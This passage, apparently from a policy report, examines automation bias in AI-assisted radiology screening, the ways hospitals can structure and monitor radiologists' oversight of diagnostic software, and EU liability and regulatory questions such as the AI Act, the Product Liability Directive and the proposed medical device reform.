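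Radiologists who gave their own verdict before seeing the output reported 40% and 25%. They rarely changed their answers afterwards, so most of that 15-point gap must reflect real differences between the two sets of findings. The gap was 28 points in the group that saw the triangle from the start, so the triangle would account for about 13 of them. These radiologists treated the threshold partly as a verdict, even though the screen showed the exact confidence level.

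In the experiment with 220 physicians, the advice also came with a confidence level, chosen at random between 65% and 94%. This number did not significantly change how sure the physicians were of their diagnoses or how useful they found the advice. When the advice was correct, non-radiologists were more accurate with boxes than with example images only if the displayed confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a confidence score will affect all its doctors in the same way.

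Manufacturers and hospitals can also change the threshold at which a mark appears. Taib and colleagues recommend considering the harm from missed cancers when setting it. Suppose 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, and a lower threshold raises the software's sensitivity from 90% to 95% but also marks another 5% of healthy women. The software then marks three more cancers and about 500 more healthy women. Readers would probably have found some of those three cancers without a mark, so the real gain would be smaller. As false marks become more common, readers may also learn to dismiss marks, including some correct ones.

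In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI's threshold affected accuracy more than the readers' vigilance did. Second readers were better at overturning wrong opinions from the AI than from a colleague, but final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%) because the chosen threshold produced too many false alarms. The paper also reports that replacing one reader with AI in ScreenTrustCAD increased the number of arbitrated cases by 38%.

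The best threshold may also depend on who reads the images. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, suggests using more sensitive software with readers who rarely call an image abnormal, and more specific software where false alarms are the greater concern. It did not test thresholds tailored to individual readers. The AI Act requires manufacturers to state their tool's accuracy, but it does not require a confidence score for each patient or prescribe how to choose a threshold.

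### Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's

If the AI's output sways a reader's first impression, the obvious remedy is to hide the output until the reader has recorded their own assessment. Fogliato and colleagues compared this with showing the output from the start. The rows marked with an asterisk cover only the findings on which expert radiologists were most likely to agree.

| | AI from the start (11 readers) | Own verdict first (8 readers) |
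|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Correct when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Correct on all findings | 91% | 90% |

Giving their own verdict first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose four points when the AI was wrong and fell two points when it was right. On these figures, giving a verdict first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and it was wrong on about 6% of findings. The differences are small compared with their margins of error, and the calculation treats false alarms and missed disease as equally serious. Still, it shows why reducing automation bias may not improve accuracy.

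The AI influenced readers less on urgent findings. When it flagged a finding that needed immediate care, readers reported it in 67% of readings where they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% of those where they gave their own verdict first. For less critical findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation.

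The main weakness of the arrangement was that the eight readers rarely changed their verdicts after seeing the AI's output. They did so in only about 5% of the cases where they disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate than they were. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. People dislike reversing a decision they have made, so this arrangement can replace automation bias with automation neglect.

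Other readers have revised their answers far more often. In Cîrlig's experiment, residents saw their earlier answers alongside the AI's output and made more changes towards the experts' category than away from it. Cîrlig and colleagues report that these changes had mixed causes and that the AI had sometimes pointed out a finding the resident had overlooked. A resident who changes her answer after looking again at such a finding is using the AI well, unlike one who changes it only because she trusts the AI more than herself.

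In the Milan study, giving a verdict before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice. It misled them in 65 of 180 altered cases when they saw it before giving a verdict and in 61 of 180 when they saw it after. The two counts differ slightly in what they measure, because when the advice came after, only abandoning a correct verdict counted as an error. Heat maps roughly halved both rates, but the same reservations about the order of the rounds apply. Experiments with laypeople are also inconsistent. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which deciding first reduced reliance on wrong advice and another in which it made no detectable difference.

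The added time appears modest. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds in one group of veterinary radiologists and 152 in the other, and the mean was about 190 seconds in both. Times varied so much between readers that a moderate delay could have gone undetected. Radiologists read screening mammograms much faster, so a small delay matters more there. If recording a verdict added three seconds to a 16-second reading, the reading would take almost a fifth longer, and a radiologist who read 10,000 examinations a year would spend about eight more hours on them.

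The arrangement also works only if all of the AI's output stays hidden until the radiologist has assessed the images. At the German screening sites, the safety-net alert for cancers the radiologist might have overlooked appeared after that assessment, but the "normal" tag was visible in the worklist before she opened the images. Eisemann and colleagues report that the software also offered a separate list of "normal" examinations for faster reading. The tag could therefore influence how radiologists read these examinations and lead them to miss a tumour.

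Hospitals must also decide which judgments radiologists record before seeing the AI's output. In an experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, residents sometimes chose the right BI-RADS group and then recommended the next step that a misleading risk estimate implied. The opposite, a wrong group with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. If a radiologist records only the category before seeing the AI's advice, that advice can still influence whether she orders a biopsy. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 simulation on collapsed lungs, addressed this problem by asking doctors for a diagnosis before they saw the AI's marks and asking afterwards whether they would order a CT scan. According to its title, AI redirected CT use rather than reducing it.

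The AI Act allows manufacturers to build this reading order into their products but does not require it. The Act's general requirement for effective oversight could support using it, but the evidence so far would make it hard to argue that oversight is effective only with this reading order.

### Warnings, practice and accountability

Training is the remedy the AI Act most clearly calls for, because the Act requires hospitals to assign trained overseers and requires manufacturers to enable those overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A hospital can more easily document that its radiologists attended a course on automation bias than show that they make fewer errors afterwards.

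Understanding how a tool works does not seem to be enough to prevent automation bias. The veterinary radiologists could not start until they had correctly answered ten questions about the task and the AI's output. Those who saw the output from the start still agreed with its errors more often than their colleagues did. Everyone took the test, so the experiment can't show whether the test helped, but it clearly did not remove the AI's influence.

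Exposure to an aid's failures during training is more promising. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Participants who had experienced the aid's failures later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned. This is a change in behaviour rather than only in awareness, but more checking does not guarantee correct decisions. The participants were not doctors, and a wrong diagnosis of a machine fault is easier to verify than a missing mark on a mammogram.

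Feedback may matter more than explanation. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) describes an experiment outside medicine in which explanations made a model easier to interpret but did not significantly improve people's performance. That study instead emphasised the role of feedback on outcomes. In screening, feedback on a missed cancer can take years, but training on old mammograms with known outcomes could provide it within minutes.

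Several radiologists recommend this kind of training. Pesapane wants residents to learn how a model fails in their local population and how it affects their own perception. His team also proposes teaching with cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* provides examples of AI output on real chest X-rays for teaching. Elnaeem recommends treating every automated ultrasound measurement as preliminary, checking that the software has measured between the right points and repeating the measurement by hand if in doubt.

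These recommendations are expert opinion, and none comes with a measured reduction in errors. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (2026) states that direct evidence from breast imaging is limited and describes some of the biases it discusses as theoretical.

A controlled study of training can still measure the wrong outcome for automation bias. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists’ Trust* compared two introductory tutorials, one informative and one reflective, for an AI tool that assesses lung nodules. It also compared AI output with and without explanations. It predicted that explanations would improve radiologists' understanding and trust and lead them to use the AI's recommendations more often. All these predictions could hold even if radiologists became worse at noticing wrong recommendations.

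Dratsch also suggests making readers feel accountable for their decisions. The idea has some experimental support from outside medicine. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer errors of automation bias when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

However, wrong advice still misled clinicians in two later experiments, even though they were held accountable for their performance. Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists that their performance would be compared with that of the other participants, and Kayser and colleagues doubled the pay of the top fifth of participants. Neither experiment included a group without these incentives, so the incentives may have helped somewhat.

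What readers are accountable for also matters. A radiologist who expects her hospital to examine her missed cancers and needless recalls has a reason to check the AI's output carefully. If she expects questions only when she has overruled the AI, agreeing with it is safer for her.

A good test of training would randomly assign radiologists to practise on AI failures or to receive only a warning. Some weeks later, both groups would read cases that included real misses by the software and many correct results. Suppose practice raised the share of the software's missed cancers that radiologists caught from 39%, the Nottingham figure, to 55%. Detecting this improvement by the usual statistical standards would take about 150 readings of missed cancers per group, or 11 radiologists reading 14 each. The actual number would need to be somewhat higher because one radiologist's readings tend to resemble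 each other. The readings of correct results would show whether the trained group had become better at spotting errors or had simply stopped trusting the software.

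## What a hospital can do to make oversight work, and who is liable when it fails

Radiologists need time to practise on cases where the software failed, or to record a verdict before seeing its output, and the hospital decides how much time they have. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't define these terms. The hospital can also turn each requirement into an arrangement that an outsider could check.

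### Competence, training, authority and support

A hospital could check whether an overseer is competent with a particular tool by asking which cancers the tool missed in local tests, what score triggers a mark, and which patients the manufacturer excludes. Van Leeuwen, Doorn and Gelderblom (2025), in *The AI Act*, distinguish general knowledge of AI from knowledge of the specific system, and note that staff may need retraining when an update adds functions. Managers undermine this requirement when, to meet a productivity target, they assign reading to whoever is free, such as a resident who has never seen the tool miss anything.

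The best proof of training is a record of the local cases each radiologist has worked through, including some that the software got wrong. Training sessions are easy to cancel when a backlog grows, and backlogs are common. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports that demand for scans in the United Kingdom is growing faster than the number of radiologists, who are under pressure to report promptly.

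Authority means that a radiologist can overrule the software, and a named person can switch it off, without being penalised. Falling behind on a target can be a penalty, just as a reprimand can. Suppose a department expects a radiologist to read 150 mammograms an hour, or one every 24 seconds. A radiologist who doubts a "normal" tag and spends three minutes comparing the images with earlier ones falls six or seven examinations behind. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a written reason and a meeting, radiologists who agree can meet the target more easily. To detect this problem, a hospital can check whether the radiologists who disagree most often are also the ones who miss their targets.

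Support is mostly a matter of time and staff. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44%. A hospital that cuts reading posts to match has none of the saved time left for difficult images, training or monitoring. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) quotes a European radiologist who ran AI monitoring "voluntarily without getting paid". An inspector could ask the hospital whose job plans include hours for oversight, and which hours those are.

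### What departments do now

Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, 10 in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still in early testing. Those who had evaluated a tool usually compared its results with finished radiology reports by hand. Only one described using language-processing software to extract diagnoses from the reports. Another said the vendor had offered no suggestions for monitoring and no way to send feedback.

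Typical departments probably did less than this, because Chow and colleagues sought out radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, and the interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company, already knew nine of them. An older survey, *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022), also suggests this. It included 276 radiologists who had used AI in practice. Of the 185 who answered a question about whether they compared the software's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologists', 58.4% did not.

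The gap appears to have continued after those early projects. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Kicky van Leeuwen said that most institutions test software thoroughly before introducing it but invest little in what happens afterwards, according to DI Europe's *Ethical AI*.

Many radiologists don't know the rules either. In *Impact of AI on radiology*, Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of the European Society of Radiology. Of those who used AI devices, 29% considered themselves familiar with the MDR and with post-market surveillance, the monitoring of a device after it goes on sale, compared with 10% of those who did not. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* reports that 24.8% of healthcare professionals at a single Romanian centre said they were familiar with the AI Act and 45.0% with the MDR. Respondents who had witnessed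 an AI error or near miss knew more about liability and were more willing to report problems, but they were also more defensive. They were as willing as their colleagues to adopt AI.

### Before the software reads its first patient

A tool that performed well elsewhere may do worse on a hospital's own scanners, imaging protocols and patients. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* therefore recommends that hospitals test even widely sold tools on representative local images and adjust the threshold if needed.

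The test needs enough cancers to be informative. A hospital that screens 20,000 women a year, of whom 6 in 1,000 have cancer, would have 120 cancers a year, including interval cancers, which surface only later. A random sample of 2,000 old mammograms would contain about 12, far too few to measure sensitivity. If the hospital instead used all 360 cancers from three past years, plus a sample of healthy women, it could measure a sensitivity of 90% to within about three percentage points. It would have to include the interval cancers, because a test restricted to cancers that radiologists had found would overstate the software's sensitivity. At 90% sensitivity, the test would also identify about 36 cancers that the tool had missed, which would be ideal for training.

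A hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of a field that uses similar software, advises institutions to decide beforehand which failures are unacceptable and when staff should not use the system. It also says the purchase should settle access to data, the policy on updates and who is responsible after an adverse event. An imaging department could also require an option to hide the output until the reader has recorded a verdict. The hospital would then have a record of whether the software changed readers' minds.

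The radiologist on duty can oversee individual cases, but someone else has to monitor trends, and that person needs hours in their job plan and a deputy for holidays. Chow's interviewees suggested involving the hospital's medical device safety officer and medical physicists, who already check that scanners work safely. One British interviewee said that many hospital trusts still had no AI committee and did not know who should sit on one. Another preferred governance by regional imaging networks, which could spare small hospitals some of the work. A third warned that regional directives may not suit a local department.

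### Logging disagreement and watching for drift

An automatic log of disagreements between radiologists and the software is better than an on-screen button for reporting them. If radiologists record a first verdict, the system can compare it with the software's output and the final report without an extra click. Several of Chow's interviewees distrusted the button. Some radiologists never press it, and those who do are more likely to report errors than correct results.

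*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a study of software for prostate biopsies, gives a useful list of what to record, including the model version, the scanner, the software's output, the final diagnosis, whether the specialist changed the diagnosis after seeing the output, and why. The reasons take the most work to record because somebody has to type them. A department could ask for a reason only when a reader changes her first diagnosis. Switching to the software's answer would then take at least as much work as keeping her own.

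The ESR's recommendations of December 2025 cover the handling of such data. Two experts drafted 13 statements, 14 specialists voted on them in two rounds, and 12 of the statements reached the required 75% agreement. Cuocolo and colleagues recommend that hospitals collect data through a department-wide or hospital-wide system run by dedicated staff, rather than depend on volunteers. Manufacturers should provide a monitoring platform from the day they install the tool, showing its baseline accuracy with confidence intervals so that users can tell when performance has fallen. Manufacturers should also review the data every 6 to 12 months and present the results to hospitals, and any hospital using a tool should be able to request combined data from all the tool's users. If a problem is serious enough, the hospital should consider telling the referring doctor or the patient.

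The recommendations are not binding, and they leave the periodic review to the manufacturer. One of Chow's interviewees objected to letting vendors "mark their own homework". More importantly for human oversight, none of the 12 statements covers measuring how often readers catch the software's errors. A platform that followed all 12 could confirm that the software still detects 90% of cancers without measuring whether radiologists are finding fewer and fewer of the remaining 10%.

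Software updates and new scanners call for separate checks. Elnaeem advises departments to verify a tool's measurements again whenever the version changes, because manufacturers can alter an algorithm under a plan the regulator approved in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* goes further, calling for documented approval of every update and a way to return to the old version. A hospital could run the old and new versions on images of the 360 cancers from its first test before the new one is used on patients.

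That method does not work for a new scanner, because all the stored images come from the old one. The hospital can instead track how often the software tags examinations "normal". At the German screening sites, it did so for 56.7% of them. Our example hospital reads about 1,670 examinations a month, enough that chance alone would rarely move the monthly figure by more than 2.4 points. A jump to 62% after a scanner upgrade would therefore stand out within weeks, long before anyone knew which women had cancer. That would be a good reason to investigate, though the cause might be a different group of women coming for screening rather than worse software.

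### Twelve tests a year

Monitoring the readers is much harder. If the software misses 10% of the example hospital's 120 cancers, the readers get 12 chances a year to catch a miss. Suppose they catch six. Their estimated success rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 79%. Of the cancers the software missed, the Nottingham readers found 71% when they read alone and 39% when they used it. Both figures lie inside the interval, so even with a full year of perfect records, the hospital could not tell which one better describes its own readers.

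The records would not be perfect, either. The hospital learns within weeks about the six cancers that its readers caught, but the other six are found only as interval cancers or at the next screening round, perhaps two years later. Until then, the hospital sees only the number of catches. If that number rose from six to 12, the readers might have become more vigilant, or the software might have started missing twice as many cancers.

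Override rates are even less informative. Suppose the software marks 1,000 of the 20,000 examinations. Radiologists reject 800 of these marks and recall 200 women whose examinations have no mark, which makes 1,000 overrides, or 5.00% of all examinations. Six of the recalled women have a cancer that the software missed. If the radiologists stopped finding those six cancers and changed nothing else, the override rate would fall only to 4.97%. A hospital that treated a steady 5% as proof of effective oversight would not notice the change. A very low rate is also ambiguous, because it may reflect excellent software or passive radiologists.

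Hospitals can measure oversight more precisely by pooling their data. Estimating how often readers catch cancers that the software missed, to within about 10 percentage points, requires 96 such cancers. One hospital would need eight years to collect them and would probably have changed the software by then, whereas eight hospitals would need one year. They would all have to use the same software version, threshold and reading order, or the average would not describe any of them. Even if the average were good, oversight could still have failed at one hospital.

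The American College of Radiology already runs Assess-AI, a registry that monitors how imaging AI performs at different sites. When Chow and colleagues described the registry of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, it recorded where hospitals used AI but not how well the AI performed. Kotter and colleagues hope that the European Health Data Space, the EU's planned system for sharing health records, will eventually help collect this data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) used simulation to study the feasibility of a federated service, the kind in which hospitals analyse their own records and share only the results. Sharing only results could make it easier to get permission to share patient data, a difficulty that two of Chow's interviewees raised.

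A hospital can also create more tests by inserting old mammograms with cancers that the software missed into ordinary reading lists, showing the software's real output and counting how many the readers recall. Airport security similarly projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If eight readers each saw 12 of the 36 missed cancers from the local test, the hospital would have 96 results in a year, and the reading would take about an hour in total. The margin of error would be somewhat wider than 10 points, since several readers would see the same images.

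British screening readers already assess themselves on sets of known cases, but they know when they are doing so. Hidden test cases would show how they read during routine work, though this method is largely untested with imaging AI. The hospital would have to intercept the results before anyone sent a recall letter, and the test cases would need convincing earlier images, because radiologists compare each mammogram with previous ones. Staff would also have to agree to the testing. Radiologists who expected punishment for a missed test case might recall more healthy women.

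### Switching the software off

A hospital can more easily meet its duty to suspend a risky tool if it has chosen the triggers in advance. The prostate biopsy study suggests using a rise in missed cancers, repeated quality control failures, or worse performance after an update as triggers. In a screening unit, a rise in missed cancers would often be noticed too late, so a sudden change in the share of "normal" tags should also lead to a review and, if nobody can explain it, a pause.

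The hospital must then be able to read scans without the software. A hospital that had cut its staff to match MASAI's 44% reduction in readings would have to do 79% more readings from the day it switched the software off. Its overseers would have the authority to suspend the tool, but doing so could halt screening.

The radiologist Susan Shelmerdine told the 2026 congress about a general hospital in southwest London that lost its software for prioritising chest X-rays in 2025. The funding ran out after two years of use, and staff had one week's notice. The software had cut the time for diagnostic tests on the cancer pathway from six days to three and a half. Shelmerdine wants hospitals to plan for withdrawal as carefully as for adoption, by maintaining skills and reducing use in steps. If a tool had to be withdrawn for safety reasons, staff would get even less notice. Regular reading sessions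 without the software would prepare staff for withdrawal and show whether their unaided performance was declining, the concern raised by the Polish colonoscopy study.

### Negligence by the radiologist or the hospital

If oversight fails and a patient is harmed, the AI Act gives her no right to compensation. She has to rely on national law, under which she must generally show that the radiologist or the hospital was careless and that this caused her harm. German courts routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides whether the care was adequate (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). The standard is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances with the knowledge and resources available.

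Under that standard, a wrong "normal" tag does not decide whether a radiologist was at fault. The expert would look at the image and ask whether a competent colleague would have recalled the patient. Knowing where the tumour is makes it look more obvious than it was, so a fair expert would read the image mixed in with others, without being told which one led to the claim.

A hospital is usually liable for the mistakes of the doctors it employs, and in many countries also for its own faulty organisation. A patient might argue that the reading lists were too long, that nobody had trained the overseers, or that managers ignored a warning about the software. Courts could use Article 26 as a benchmark for what a careful hospital does, even though the Act provides only for fines. A record of reading targets would then be important evidence.

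Causation remains the hardest part. Automation bias can be substantial without being the probable cause of one patient's harm, as in the earlier example of 20% and 30% miss rates. The German Civil Code reduces this difficulty in serious cases by presuming that a gross treatment error caused the patient's injury if that kind of error can cause such an injury. A radiologist who cleared a mammogram without opening the images might well have made a gross error, but one who looked properly and missed a faint tumour under a "normal" tag probably would not have.

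### The manufacturer and the new Product Liability Directive

A patient can also claim against the manufacturer, and this will soon become easier. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products that come onto the market or into service after 8 December 2026. National laws based on the 1985 directive, which did not mention software, still govern claims over earlier products.

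A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No screening software finds every cancer, so one miss does not prove a defect. The patient would have a stronger case if the software missed far more cancers than its instructions stated, or if its display predictably led radiologists to overlook unmarked tumours. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a manufacturer could hardly claim that over-reliance was unforeseeable when the AI Act names automation bias as a danger.

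The patient must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, a tool without the oversight controls in Article 14 could breach such requirements. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

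The Directive's most important provision for human oversight is Article 13, under which a manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if a third party's act or omission also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer therefore cannot reduce the patient's compensation by arguing that the radiologist should have caught the error. This removes only part of the problem Elish described, in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a faulty machine. The manufacturer may afterwards seek a contribution from the hospital under national law, and the patient may sue the hospital for negligence instead.

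A hospital that merely uses a tool is not liable under the Directive, but it becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Turning a reading aid into a replacement for the second reader might count as such a modification. The definition also includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A university hospital that trains its own fracture detector may therefore face strict liability for defects, even if it avoids the AI Act's high-risk duties. That liability depends largely on whether the hospital uses the detector "in the course of a commercial activity", which is doubtful for a public hospital.

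Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by about August. Twelve states, including Germany, had drafts, and five, including Spain, had shown no public progress. A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a patient in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new rules. The drafts also differ, and the wording proposed by Finland and Sweden could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumption for complex cases. Reed Smith expects that courts may have to decide whether the Directive permits this.

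### The AI Liability Directive that never came

The European Commission proposed separate rules for negligence claims, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. The directive would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

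Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn liability proposal back. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a debate in October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right who had led the Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

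For most image readers, the loss is smaller than this dispute suggests. A recital of the 2022 proposal said it did not need to cover harm caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with software makes that kind of decision. The proposal would have been more useful to a patient whose images no human had read.

### Whether the law rewards deference

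Michael Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with kept and deleted AI results, has also studied how jurors judge radiologists. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the American public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest abnormality, and decided whether the radiologist was liable. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

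| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and participants learned how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Contradicting a correct AI therefore left the radiologist almost 20 points worse off than working alone, while making the same mistake as the AI left her slightly better off. If real courts reacted this way, a radiologist who wanted to avoid lawsuits would follow up every mark, because patients seldom sue over a needless recall. She would gain little legal protection from searching harder where the software had marked nothing. In the example hospital, accepting the 800 marks that readers now reject would raise the recall rate from 2% to 6%.

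The experiment measured opinions about a written case, not the behaviour of radiologists. Some other evidence suggests the fear is real. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of American breast imaging specialists in which over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Two radiologists in the Munich aneurysm study said they would feel obliged to follow up marks they doubted. Whether such worries change many decisions in practice is unknown. When they do change a decision, making radiologists more aware of automation bias will not help, because these radiologists already suspect the software is wrong.

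European malpractice cases do not normally go before lay juries, so the American result might not apply. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this with 248 German physicians, who were asked to act as court experts, and with laypeople in both countries. Participants judged a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a chemotherapy dose for a patient with ovarian cancer, who then came to harm. They rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, German physicians rated accepting the advice 6.03 on average and rejecting it 5.31. When it recommended an unusual dose, the two decisions received similar ratings.

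This is weaker evidence of pressure to defer to the AI than it first appears, because a doctor who rejected the standard dose departed from normal care as well as from the AI, and still received a fairly favourable rating. A suspicious mark on a mammogram has no equivalent of a standard dose, so the result may not apply to imaging. The result does suggest that replacing jurors with medical experts would not automatically protect a radiologist who overrules the software.

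Reading the scan first without AI can reduce the penalty. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. The share who sided with the patient was 74.7% when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in view, and 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it. Reading twice takes longer, but co-author Brian Sheppard argues in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that hospitals can now make a more informed judgment about whether the benefits justify such drawbacks. The figures may change, since Bernstein notes in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's views of AI are changing quickly.

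The error rates a hospital collects by monitoring its software can also help a radiologist defend a decision to disagree with it. At the German sites, fewer than one safety-net alert in 10 led to a cancer diagnosis. A court that knew this would more readily accept that a careful radiologist rejects most alerts and occasionally rejects a correct one. The same records can help the patient. If a hospital's own tests showed that its readers caught only a third of the software's misses, and it changed nothing, the patient would have good evidence that the hospital was at fault and not just the radiologist who read her scan.

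## Should the hospital's duties sit in the AI Act or in medical device law?

The duties in Article 26 may lapse before they apply to an ordinary image reader. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the MDR and IVDR, COM(2025) 1023, that would remove AI medical devices from most of the AI Act.

AI is a small part of the reform. The German version, the European Commission's *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2025), describes certification as slow, unpredictable and expensive, which can lead manufacturers to stop supplying a device or delay its launch. AI comes up in Article 4, which in a few lines moves the MDR and the IVDR from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. CPME (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors, reproduces the article in its proposed amendments.

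### What the move would change

Section A of the AI Act's Annex I lists laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products has to meet the Act's requirements. Section B lists laws on products such as cars, trains and aircraft. For high-risk AI in those products, little of the Act applies under Article 2(2) beyond the classification rule and some clauses on how the Commission should write future rules under the Section B laws.

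After the move, a mammography tool would therefore still be "high-risk" in name. But Articles 13 and 14 would no longer bind its manufacturer, Article 26 would no longer bind the hospital, and no authority could fine either of them under the Act for poor oversight.

A new Article 5(8) of the MDR is meant to replace what the AI Act would no longer cover. It would require the Commission to take account of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act when it writes detailed rules for devices that contain high-risk AI. That section runs from Article 8 to Article 15 and covers topics including training data, logging, instructions, oversight by design and accuracy. The hospitals' duties are in Article 26, which is in Section 3, so the Commission could copy every requirement it has to consider without creating any duties for hospitals.

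The Commission might not have the power to write the hospital's duties into medical device law. The proposed Article 5(7) would let it adapt the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, or add requirements for new risks and technologies. The existing requirements cover how manufacturers design and make devices and what information they supply with them, so a rule telling hospitals to appoint overseers and give them enough time would be very different.

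The Digital Omnibus already deals with overlap between the two laws differently, by letting the Commission remove AI Act duties that duplicate the MDR. The two methods could in theory produce similar rules for manufacturers, but their results would differ if the Commission did nothing.

| | Omnibus, now law | Proposed device reform |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to devices | Most of the AI Act does not apply to devices |
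| What the Commission can do | Remove duplicate duties if the MDR protects people equally well | Add AI requirements to the device rules |
| If the Commission does nothing | Manufacturers keep all their AI Act duties | Manufacturers have only the general device rules |
| Article 26 | Applies to hospitals | Does not apply |

The move could also remove the AI literacy duty in Article 4 of the AI Act for high-risk medical devices, if Article 2(2) is read literally. A hospital would then have to support its staff's understanding of a low-risk scheduling tool, but not of software that looks for cancer. The legislators probably don't intend this, and a hospital could hardly train its staff for one and ignore the other.

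It is also uncertain which duties would apply to emergency triage systems. The reform would leave Annex III unchanged, so these systems would stay on that list. But if a triage system is also a high-risk medical device, lawyers could argue about whether Article 2(2) removes its Annex III duties too.

### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers want one set of rules for medical devices, including those with AI. MedTech Europe, the European industry association, has long argued for a sector-specific approach, and the German associations Bitkom (digital technology) and ZVEI (electrical and digital industry) make a similar case. They object to double assessment, point to the shortage of notified bodies and warn that patients will wait longer for new products.

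Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the manufacturer of a device follows the usual MDR procedure, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it, so "double assessment" would not mean two organisations inspecting the same software. The manufacturer can also combine the documents. But it still has to satisfy two laws that cover risk management, instructions and monitoring in different words, and the notified body needs people who understand both. This would burden a small company with one product more than a large one, and about 90% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission.

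The shortage of notified bodies is a more serious problem, and the timing makes it worse. The European Commission counts 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR, and they are still working through devices certified under the older directives. The extended MDR deadlines for those devices are the end of 2027 or the end of 2028, depending on the risk class. The AI Act's high-risk rules for devices start in August 2028, so notified bodies would take on AI Act assessments while rushing to finish the last of the older devices.

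Delay can harm patients as well as companies. In the MASAI trial, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI than without it. If certification delayed an equally effective tool by a year, radiologists in a programme screening 100,000 women annually would find about 140 fewer cancers at screening that year. That is an upper estimate of the harm, since they would find some of these cancers later and others might never have become dangerous. The estimate also assumes that no comparable tool is already on the market.

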